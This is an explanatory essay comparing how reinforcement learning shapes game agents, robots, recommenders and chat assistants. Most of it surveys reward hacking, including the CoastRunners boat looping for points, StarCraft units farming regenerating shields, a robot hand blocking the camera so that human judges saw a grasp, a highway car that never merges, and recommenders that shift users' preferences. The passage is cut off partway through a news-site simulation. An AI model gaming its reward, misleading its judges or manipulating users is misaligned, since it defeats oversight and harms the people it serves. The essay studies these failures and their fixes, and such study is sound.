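# What deep reinforcement learning agents reveal that chat assistants do not

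## How are reinforcement learning agents and chat assistants trained?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to act by trying things and receiving a score. Deep reinforcement learning uses deep neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose millions of adjustable numbers (the weights) determine what the program does. Over the past decade or so, researchers have used it to build programs that play video games and board games, controllers that keep four-legged robots upright, and some of the recommender systems that choose what people see on a website.

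Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by contrast, do most of their training by predicting text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning comes late and adjusts a model that already knows a great deal. Although game agents and assistants are both trained with reinforcement learning, they have tended to misbehave differently. Game agents are notorious for finding ways to score that their designers never wanted, while assistants' misbehavior mostly looks milder. Whether that difference will last, or merely reflects which systems companies happened to build first, depends a good deal on the details of training.

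### The reinforcement learning loop

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment over time. At each step it receives an observation, and its policy (the learned rule that turns observations into actions) picks an action. The environment changes, and the training process gives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, and the loop repeats. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who is never told the correct handlebar angle and learns only from staying up or falling over.

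OpenAI Five, for example, is a program that plays the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes each defend a base and try to destroy the other team's. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), roughly every 0.13 seconds of game time the policy receives about 16,000 numbers describing what a human player could see, and picks one of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. A full game takes about 20,000 decisions. The program learned by playing against itself, facing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest.

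OpenAI wanted a policy that would beat professional players, but training maximized a hand-built reward. Besides winning, this reward counted things like heroes dying and resources collected, and it subtracted whatever the opposing team earned. The team wrote it at the start of the project, using its own knowledge of the game, and found the extra signals important for successful training. Winning alone provides little feedback because it comes only once every 20,000 decisions. Nearly every system of this kind has a gap between the outcome people want and the number they can compute.

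In supervised learning, by contrast, a program studies a fixed set of examples labeled with the right answers. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a supervised learner can never learn more than its examples contain, whereas a reinforcement learner has no teacher to limit it. A reinforcement learner generates its own examples by acting, but its current behavior determines what it sees next, so it can settle into a mediocre routine and never find a better one. Designers therefore make agents explore, for instance by having them occasionally take a random action.

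An agent trained from scratch learns its behaviour from reward alone, without first imitating people. OpenAI Five was trained almost entirely this way, although OpenAI scripted a few routine decisions, such as the order in which heroes buy items.

### Discounted return

Reward usually arrives late. In most board games every move earns nothing until the last one, which earns +1, 0 or −1, and the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier moves deserve the credit. What training pushes up is therefore a weighted sum of rewards over time, the discounted return:

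G = Σ γᵗ rₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Bista gives the example of a drone serving as a flying mobile-phone mast and running low on battery. Suppose staying above a crowd earns rewards of 5, 0 and 0 over three steps, because the battery dies after the first, while flying off to recharge earns −1, 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 5 and recharging is worth −1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 10) = 7.1, so training favours recharging. With γ = 0.5, staying is still worth 5, but recharging is worth only −1 + (0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 10) = 1.5, so training favours staying. The designers' choice of γ can therefore change which behaviour training favours, even when the rewards are the same.

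As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ has a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 gives ten steps. For much of its training, OpenAI Five used a γ of about 0.9993, which Berner and colleagues convert to a horizon of 180 seconds of game time. When they resumed training with longer horizons, the agent won more often against its earlier self, with diminishing returns up to the longest horizons they tried (6 to 12 minutes).

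### Trial and error, and planning

A policy can do well over many minutes without simulating the future. OpenAI Five does no lookahead search. Its network takes in an observation and outputs an action, and any foresight the policy has is already in the weights. Researchers call this model-free learning, where a "model" is a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the model as the only optional element of a reinforcement learning system.

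Learning without a model of the environment takes a huge amount of experience. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and Berner and colleagues found that reusing each piece of game data even two or three times could halve the speed of learning. The trained agent was very strong at one game, Dota 2. It beat the world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, playing with 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

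MuZero, a DeepMind program, learns a model of a game and plans with it. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) gave it no rules for the three board games except which moves were legal in the current position. MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns the current position into an internal state. The second uses that state and a candidate move to predict the next state and any immediate reward. The third estimates from a state which moves are promising and how the game will end.

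To choose a move in Go, MuZero simulates 800 lines of play from the current position. Each line follows moves that look good or that the search has hardly tried. When a line reaches a new state, a neural network estimates the state's value, and MuZero uses the estimate to update its ratings of the moves that led there. MuZero then favours the moves that the search visited most. Training brings the network's initial move preferences closer to those produced by the search, and its value predictions closer to the result of the game, so the next search starts from better guesses.

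MuZero's internal states are trained only to predict reward, value and choice of move, so they need not resemble a board and can leave out anything that doesn't affect scoring. With this training, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that DeepMind had given the rules, and set new records for average score across 57 Atari video games. When the researchers switched to a model-free training objective and removed the search, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

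Still, the two approaches are less distinct than their names suggest. A fully trained MuZero played Atari games well even when researchers cut its search to a single simulation, so that it acted on its policy alone. The researchers concluded that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training. An agent that acts without planning can therefore still draw on a great deal of earlier planning, which is hard to detect from its behavior.

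### Robots and recommender systems

Engineers now commonly train controllers for legged robots entirely in simulation and then transfer the finished policy to the robot, according to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026). The rewards tend to combine many terms. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a project on four-legged robots, the reward gives a weight of 10 to keeping a proper gait and 5 to matching the commanded speed. It subtracts a little for motor effort and much more for exceeding a joint's speed limit. In *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026), which is about robots that manipulate things with their feet, the walking controller takes just three numbers as commands, for forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The review notes that even a simple reward for tracking a set speed can prevent a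 robot from learning to jump over a gap.

Many recommender systems are not reinforcement learning agents. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, observe that companies typically optimize recommender systems for immediate feedback such as clicks. *RecoMind* (2025) calls such models "greedy" and contrasts them with policies that maximize total reward over a session. Matveev and colleagues built a music recommender of the second kind. Its action is the next track, its reward is 1 for a "like" plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track that the user hears, and its discount factor is 0.9. It learned from records of past sessions, and its policy started as a copy of a model that predicts the next track, so it wasn't trained from scratch.

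Some companies optimise for longer-term outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal objective for Pinterest that gives a reward of 1 whenever a user comes back within a set time. Return visits are too rare, too delayed and too hard to trace to any one recommendation to train on directly, so Pinterest instead rewards earlier behaviour that predicts a return, such as saving items. It now uses these substitute rewards in its home feed, search and notifications.

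### The stages of an assistant's training

A chat assistant is a language model that developers first train on human text and then train further to answer users helpfully. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining. At each point in a huge body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as a sum of log-probabilities, Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The text itself provides the training signal, so nobody has to grade the model's predictions. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes as having "knowledge without behavior".

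Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect a much smaller set of instructions with good responses, and the model learns from these demonstrations by predicting the responses in the same way as before. *Controllable AI* (2026) argues that this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the kind of signal. People compare several answers to the same prompt and rank them. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, developers use thousands of these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The human judges are therefore one step removed: the reward is a prediction of their approval. *What Broke & Why* is blunt about the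 result, which "shapes taste well and correctness poorly". (Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a shortcut called direct preference optimization.)

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as running software tests or comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who want reasoning or agent work often skip preference tuning and go straight from fine-tuning to RLVR. A model can learn when to search again, which path to commit to and when to stop at this stage, because it is the only one that grades the outcome of a whole attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an official review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training (everything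 after pretraining, including RLVR) and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

Reinforcement learning for language models uses almost the same loop as in Dota 2. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) describes the observation as the prompt plus the text so far, an action as the next token, and the reward as the checker's verdict on the finished answer. A game agent trained from scratch starts by acting randomly, whereas a language model starts with what it has learned from human text, and a penalty in the training objective usually discourages it from moving far from that starting point.

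Clay and colleagues tested how much that starting point matters by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after a slow start. A smaller model that produced it about 0.5% of the time didn't learn to, because it almost never earned a reward. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, however, reinforcement learning could teach models behaviour that they had almost never shown before. The slogan in *What Broke & Why* that reinforcement learning is "a sculptor, not a source" fits the first result, but the second shows that it is too strong. How much of an assistant's behaviour comes from reward rather than human text therefore depends on how informative the reward is.

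### Terms and comparison

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, so the same behaviour under many different conditions is good evidence of one, and a single strange answer is not enough to establish it.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome, adjusting when circumstances change. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines a stricter version, planning towards internally represented goals, in which a policy consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes the policy favours.

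Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It requires a flaw in the reward, but the model does not have to think about the reward. In reward-seeking, by contrast, a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in new situations, a policy competently pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. Ngo and colleagues distinguish it from capability misgeneralization, in which the policy becomes incompetent outside its training conditions.

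The table below describes typical systems, and every row has exceptions. The robot row, for instance, covers controllers that learn by reinforcement and leaves out newer models such as Gemini Robotics, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as general-purpose AI. The last column also needs care. An assistant will answer questions about its own conduct, but Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which language models gave plausible reasons for an answer and omitted the shortcut that had produced it.

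| System | Source of behaviour | Objective | Time horizon | Breadth of ability | Can people question it in words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game agents | Reward, through self-play or repeated play; some add search with a learned model | Game score or victory, often with hand-built extra rewards | Minutes in Dota 2; the whole game in Go and chess | Usually one game per trained network | No |
| Robot controllers | Reward, mostly in simulation | Matching a commanded movement, minus penalties for effort and strain | Short: the reward scores tracking from moment to moment | A few physical skills on one type of body | No; the controller takes numbers as commands |
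| Recommender systems | Records of user behaviour; sometimes reinforcement learning on top | Clicks, likes and saves; increasingly, return visits | One click, one session, or days and weeks where return visits count | One task across a very large catalogue | Usually not |
| Chat assistants | Human text first, then demonstrations, then reward | Predicting text, then predicted human approval and passing automatic checks | One answer, or a whole task when the assistant works with tools | Very broad | Yes, though its account of itself may be wrong |

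## How do game-playing agents and simulated robots exploit their environments?

There are two ways an agent can exploit the gap between what its designers want and what they reward. Sometimes the reward is flawed because it is based on something that usually accompanies success, and the agent learns to achieve that without succeeding. In other cases the reward is sound, but the environment permits something nobody foresaw, such as pushing an object through a wall. The difference matters mainly because it determines whether designers have to rewrite the reward or change the environment by fixing a bug or adding a missing rule.

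Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, 16 of them new firsthand accounts from the scientists involved. They call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment's rules together define the task. A few of the cases below could fall on either side.

### Flawed rewards

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for completing it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers who included the game in a set of racing tests assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent they trained instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they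 reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

The agent scored above the human level, which is also what success would have looked like, so the problem was visible only in the boat's behavior. OpenAI reported no fix for this agent, but listed approaches it was exploring, such as having agents imitate human players or asking people to rate whole episodes.

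A toy example shows how looping can be worth more to an agent than finishing. Suppose that finishing takes 5 steps, gives a reward of 10 and ends the game, while a loop gives a reward of 1 every 4 steps forever. With discount factor γ, finishing is worth 10γ⁵ and the loop is worth γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴/(1 − γ⁴).

| Discount factor γ | Rough horizon | Value of finishing | Value of looping |
|---|---|---|---|
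| 0.8 | 5 steps | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9.5 | 24.4 |

The exploit ranks higher once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.973, a horizon of about 37 steps. Valuing the future more therefore favors the exploit, which is a problem because longer horizons also helped OpenAI Five win at Dota 2.

There are several ways to rescue the toy race. At γ = 0.99 the designers could raise the prize for finishing from 10 to 26. Or they could end every game after 40 steps, which cuts the value of looping to about 8.1, below the 9.5 for finishing. So it is hard to pin the flaw on the reward alone. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about CoastRunners: with the targets laid out a little differently, or without the lagoon, the boat probably wouldn't have gone in circles. (The calculation also only compares what the two behaviours are worth. An agent that explores badly may never find either.)

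Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, as OpenAI did for Dota 2. This is called reward shaping, and Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that experts usually arrive at such rewards by ad hoc trial and error. DeepMind (2020) warns that shaping can change which policy is best unless the added rewards are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is any score for how promising a state is. The agent gains the bonus when it moves to a better state and loses it when it returns. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same whatever the agent does, so going in circles earns nothing extra. The points for hitting targets in CoastRunners aren't potential-based, because the boat keeps them each time it comes round.

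Researchers found a similar problem in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes learning from wins and losses alone as "prohibitively hard" in most of these battles. The default reward in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) therefore also gives points for damage and kills, with a bonus for winning. But one of the game's races, the Protoss, has shields that regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the trained units would avoid killing a Protoss enemy so that its shields could recover and they could damage it again, over and over. The designers later patched the exploit, though Dharna and colleagues don't explain how.

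NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carry it back to the surface. Winning is so rare that researchers commonly train agents on the game's score instead, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition "camped" on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper, and they don't describe a fix for this behavior.

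Some flaws are easier to fix. A programmer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and, to encourage exploration, rewarded it for any screen that looked different enough from those it had already seen. The agent left its starting room and then got stuck at a spot in the first town where animated water and flowers kept producing new images. Whidden saw where it was stuck, worked out the cause and raised the threshold for what counted as new. The agent then explored the rest of the map.

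These flaws were all accidents, but Osei (2026) built one on purpose in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A cleaning agent on a 5-by-5 grid could either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward came from a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt. The trained agent reached a sensor reading of 23, close to the maximum of 24, but delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei had also added a bonus to help the agent navigate, but it didn't cause this behavior because it was potential-based. Potential-based shaping keeps the bonus from creating a new flaw, but it can't fix a flaw in the underlying reward.

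Osei then penalized the agent for covering dirt and for ending an episode while still holding dirt. The repaired agent never used the rug and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. It had also trained on demonstrations of proper cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's results moved back towards the old ones. So the penalty alone may not have been enough. Covering dirt takes one action, while delivering it takes a long chain of actions that random exploration seldom completes. All the training took place on one small map.

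An agent can also fool a person who judges its behavior in place of a sensor, as when a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp objects.

### Flawed environments

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes two teams of agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders were rewarded for staying hidden and seekers for finding them, and neither team was directly rewarded for touching the objects. The first version of the playground had no edges, and Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders always won by grabbing a wall and running backwards behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

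With that exploit gone, the agents began to behave as the researchers had hoped. After about 25 million episodes the hiders were barricading themselves in with boxes, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. At around 380 million episodes, the seekers started bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders also found a way to remove ramps from the game by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which forced them through the wall. The reward had no obvious flaw, since the seekers were meant to find hiders. Dharna and colleagues mention no fix for box surfing.

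The StarCraft battles had a flaw of this kind too. When researchers trained units there without reward shaping, the rewards went up and training seemed to be going well. But according to Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, the units had learned to run out of the area that the training software controlled. StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over and fought the battle for them. Rewarding victory instead of damage removes the incentive to farm shields, but it did not fix this flaw in the software. The designers fixed it by changing the boundary rules so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues add that if the designers had instead penalized units for leaving the area, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. The classification therefore depends partly on how the designers repair the problem.

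The next case is less clearly an exploit. Simulated humanoids usually learn to walk in an environment that restarts whenever the torso drops too low, partly because thrashing on the ground makes it hard to tell which earlier steps were good. Batra and colleagues removed that cutoff while using an algorithm that searches for many different gaits and classifies each one by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. They assumed that a share of zero was impossible. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to propel itself forward with its hips, torso and hands in the air, its feet hardly touching the ground. The measurement of foot contact made this easy to spot, and the usual cutoff would have prevented it. Since the researchers were looking for unusual gaits, the result is better evidence that a routine safeguard can hide what a body is able to do than that anything went wrong.

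In the last case the environment was a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber trained one network to predict what happens next in the video game Doom, then trained a small controller entirely inside those predictions. The controller scored well, but in some runs the monsters never fired a fireball. When one began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, which doesn't happen in real Doom. The controller could read the predicting network's internal state, and it had learned movements that led the network to make wrong predictions, so such a policy fails in the actual game.

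*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that, apart from some degenerate cases, an imperfect model always contains such a reversal within any broad set of policies. An accurate model limits how large the reversals can be, but the limit loosens quickly as the horizon grows. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than 0.0001. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the paper's simpler bound rules out any reversal larger than about 0.01, out of a maximum return of 10. At γ = 0.99, it rules out only those larger than about 1, out of a maximum of 100. Actual reversals may be much smaller than these worst-case limits. One family of methods defends against reversals with pessimism. MOReL, for instance, treats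 any move as a dead end where the model's predictions are too uncertain.

Engineers routinely have to work out whether an exploit comes from a bad reward or a buggy simulator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue" and advises logging the real task measure separately from the training reward. If a policy does something that looks impossible, engineers can check whether a hand-written script reproduces it.

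### Move 37

The same kind of search also produces results that people admire. In the second game of a 2016 match in Seoul against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board as its 37th move. By convention, players made that kind of move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalled in an interview that Go players were shocked and thought the operator might have made a mistake. The stone proved well placed, and AlphaGo won the game.

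A later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Silver says top players now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences.

Dharna and colleagues attribute the breakthroughs and the exploits to the same optimization process, and it's hard to see what in that process could separate them. Both the boat and AlphaGo settled on something no sensible human would have tried, because it scored well. In Go, training rewards winning, which is also what people want, and the rules are exact, so a win counts however strange the moves. In CoastRunners, though, the boat could score well without doing well in the race. Designers therefore can't get rid of exploits by discouraging strange behaviour, because that would also discourage moves like AlphaGo's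 move 37.

### How common is this?

The 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected show that exploits turn up in many different games and simulators built by competent people. They can't show how often exploits occur, because they were chosen for being surprising and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened.

They also leave out duller failures, in which the agent never learns the task. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that hand-written bots beat deep reinforcement learning by a large margin in the 2021 competition, and that no entrant came close to winning the game. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap in median score at more than four to one and finds that larger scale alone didn't close it. If no agent could have reached the amulet anyway, those that camped on the early levels to farm points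 may have been doing close to the best they could.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few papers to measure how often optimizing a proxy, or stand-in, for the true reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The researchers generated thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, and gave each a random "true" reward. They then blended in a second random reward to make proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. As they optimized each proxy harder, the true reward rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

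That figure doesn't carry over to real projects. Designers don't draw their rewards at random, so their proxies should be better than these. On the other hand, the researchers computed each policy with a planning algorithm that is given the environment's rules, so no agent failed to learn, and the count leaves out proxies that did harm from the start. The drop tended to be larger when the agent valued the future more, as in the toy race, but the correlation was very weak (about 0.07). The distance between the proxy and the true reward mattered more.

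### Do more capable agents exploit more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how a network's size affects its exploitation of flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained policies of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored the policies on the true reward, which measured what they actually wanted. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly as the policies' behaviour changed.

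In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. The goal was short commutes, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the people stuck on the ramp had very long commutes. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this behavior.

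Checking beforehand that the proxy and true rewards usually agree would not have helped much either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most of their tasks, including tasks where reward hacking occurred. A correlation reflects the behaviour that produced the data, and training moves the agent away from that behaviour.

The researchers deliberately wrote flawed rewards, so the five out of nine doesn't estimate how often designers go wrong. Some of the "true" rewards are also debatable. In the insulin task, the agent minimized the patient's health risk, and it counts as misaligned because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a poorer patient. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it ignored the political damage from acting before the public could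 see the danger. One could call these disagreements about values rather than exploits. The traffic result is much harder to dismiss that way. In Riverraid, where the reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks mostly just flew better, and the true score rose with the proxy. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing.

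Evidence from language models is mixed. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long programming tasks, more capable models hacked less, and in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models of three sizes exploited a weak grader at similar rates. A plausible reason is that capability makes exploits easier to find but also makes the intended task easier to do, and an agent that can earn the reward honestly has less to gain from a shortcut. In the highway task, honest merging could never score as well as blocking the ramp, so extra capability could only make things worse.

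### What the theorems prove

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could be safe to optimize without limit. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rewards are "hackable" if there is any pair of policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

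In words, moving from one policy to the other improves matters by one measure and worsens them by the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's values form an unhackable pair, because whenever one set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, it is worth at least as much to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

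The main theorem covers policies that can choose actions with any mixture of probabilities. Over all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This follows from treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. A reward is then a direction in that space, and a policy's value is how far it lies along that direction. If two rewards have even slightly different directions, some small step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Such a step is always available because the policies fill a whole region of the space. The same is true of nearly optimal policies, which also fill a region.

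With a finite list of policies, there are gaps between the points that represent them, and a useful unhackable proxy always exists as long as the points don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this last condition, which was missing from the original theorem. The cleaning robot is an example of the finite case because it has only eight possible combinations of rooms.

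This strong result shows what could happen but gives little evidence about what will. The definition counts even trivial reversals, as well as harmless ones in which some policy would score badly on the proxy but do enormous good. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". At the time, they judged that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice by taking some care.

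*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold by counting a policy as reward hacking only if it does worse on the true reward than some baseline, such as typical human driving. The car that stops on the ramp meets this definition, but a policy doesn't meet it merely by being a little worse than the best available one.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a simplified reward is safe to maximize over every possible policy. Skalse and colleagues also apply this to rewards learned from human judgments, which they consider almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such a reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

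## What happens when people are part of what is being optimized?

When designers can't write a good reward by hand, they can ask people which behavior looks better and train on the answers, as developers do with RLHF for chat assistants. OpenAI and DeepMind had earlier used this method on game agents and simulated robots, as described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, selected because the program's predictions about them were the most uncertain. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of what their agents did.

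In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to block the camera's view of the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. Dharna and colleagues point out that the judges saw the scene from a single angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge.

This looks like deception, but the agent doesn't need to know that anyone is watching. Presumably some of the hand's early positions happened to look like a grasp, people preferred those clips, and training made such positions more common. The judges' poor view of depth was a fixed weakness in the setup, like the buggy physics in hide-and-seek, and better visual cues were enough to correct it. But people who use a system for months change over that time. Their tastes, opinions and trust affect how they respond, so a system that influences those things also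 influences its own future reward.

### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes news recommendation as the same kind of loop a game agent goes through. The state is a record of what the system recently recommended and what the user clicked. The action is recommending the next article, the reward is a click or a like, and a discount factor sets how much weight later clicks get.

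A record of clicks leaves out why people click. In one example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for the two, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Clicks therefore depend on users' real interests, which are hidden from the system and can change with what users read.

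A recommendation can therefore earn reward by suiting the user, who clicks on it, or by changing the user, who then clicks more on later recommendations. Designers want the first, but a click earns the same reward either way.

A toy example shows why the horizon matters. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, but a single right-wing article irritates them so much that they click on 60% of left-wing articles from then on. The table gives the expected number of clicks.

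| Recommendations counted | Left-wing every time | One right-wing, then left-wing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 17.5 |

A system that maximizes only the next click never provokes the user, because provocation loses 0.3 clicks now and the later gain doesn't count. Provocation is the better strategy over three or more recommendations, or in an endless series if the discount factor γ exceeds 0.6. A system that maximizes only the next click can still do harm. Showing someone left-wing articles all day may change them too, but training doesn't reward the system for that change.

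Irritating people is only one way a system might influence them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note that some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, and that people with stronger tastes may engage more. A system that optimizes over a long enough horizon therefore has an incentive to shift people towards such tastes.

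Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering" and propose a test for it, which compares the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two ever recommend different things in the same state, the system is exploiting its influence over users. This definition is helpful because it doesn't depend on intentions, which nobody knows how to check in a recommender.

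They also distinguish user tampering from an agent's interference with its own reward function. In user tampering, the reward function stays as the designers wrote it (a click is still worth 1), and the user is part of the environment. Several proposed defenses against reward interference therefore don't carry over. Some require that the hidden variable, in this case the user's interests, leave no trace in later states, but a recommender without any such trace couldn't recommend anything sensible. Another rewards the system according to a model of the user's tastes made at the start, so someone who later became interested in politics independently of the feed would still get very little political content.

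### Two simulations

To see whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small artificial news site. Each user received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user. "Strong left" users, for example, initially clicked on 40% of the left-wing articles they were shown and 10% of the others. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. This rule simplifies research findings that exposure to opposing views on social media sometimes increased polarization.

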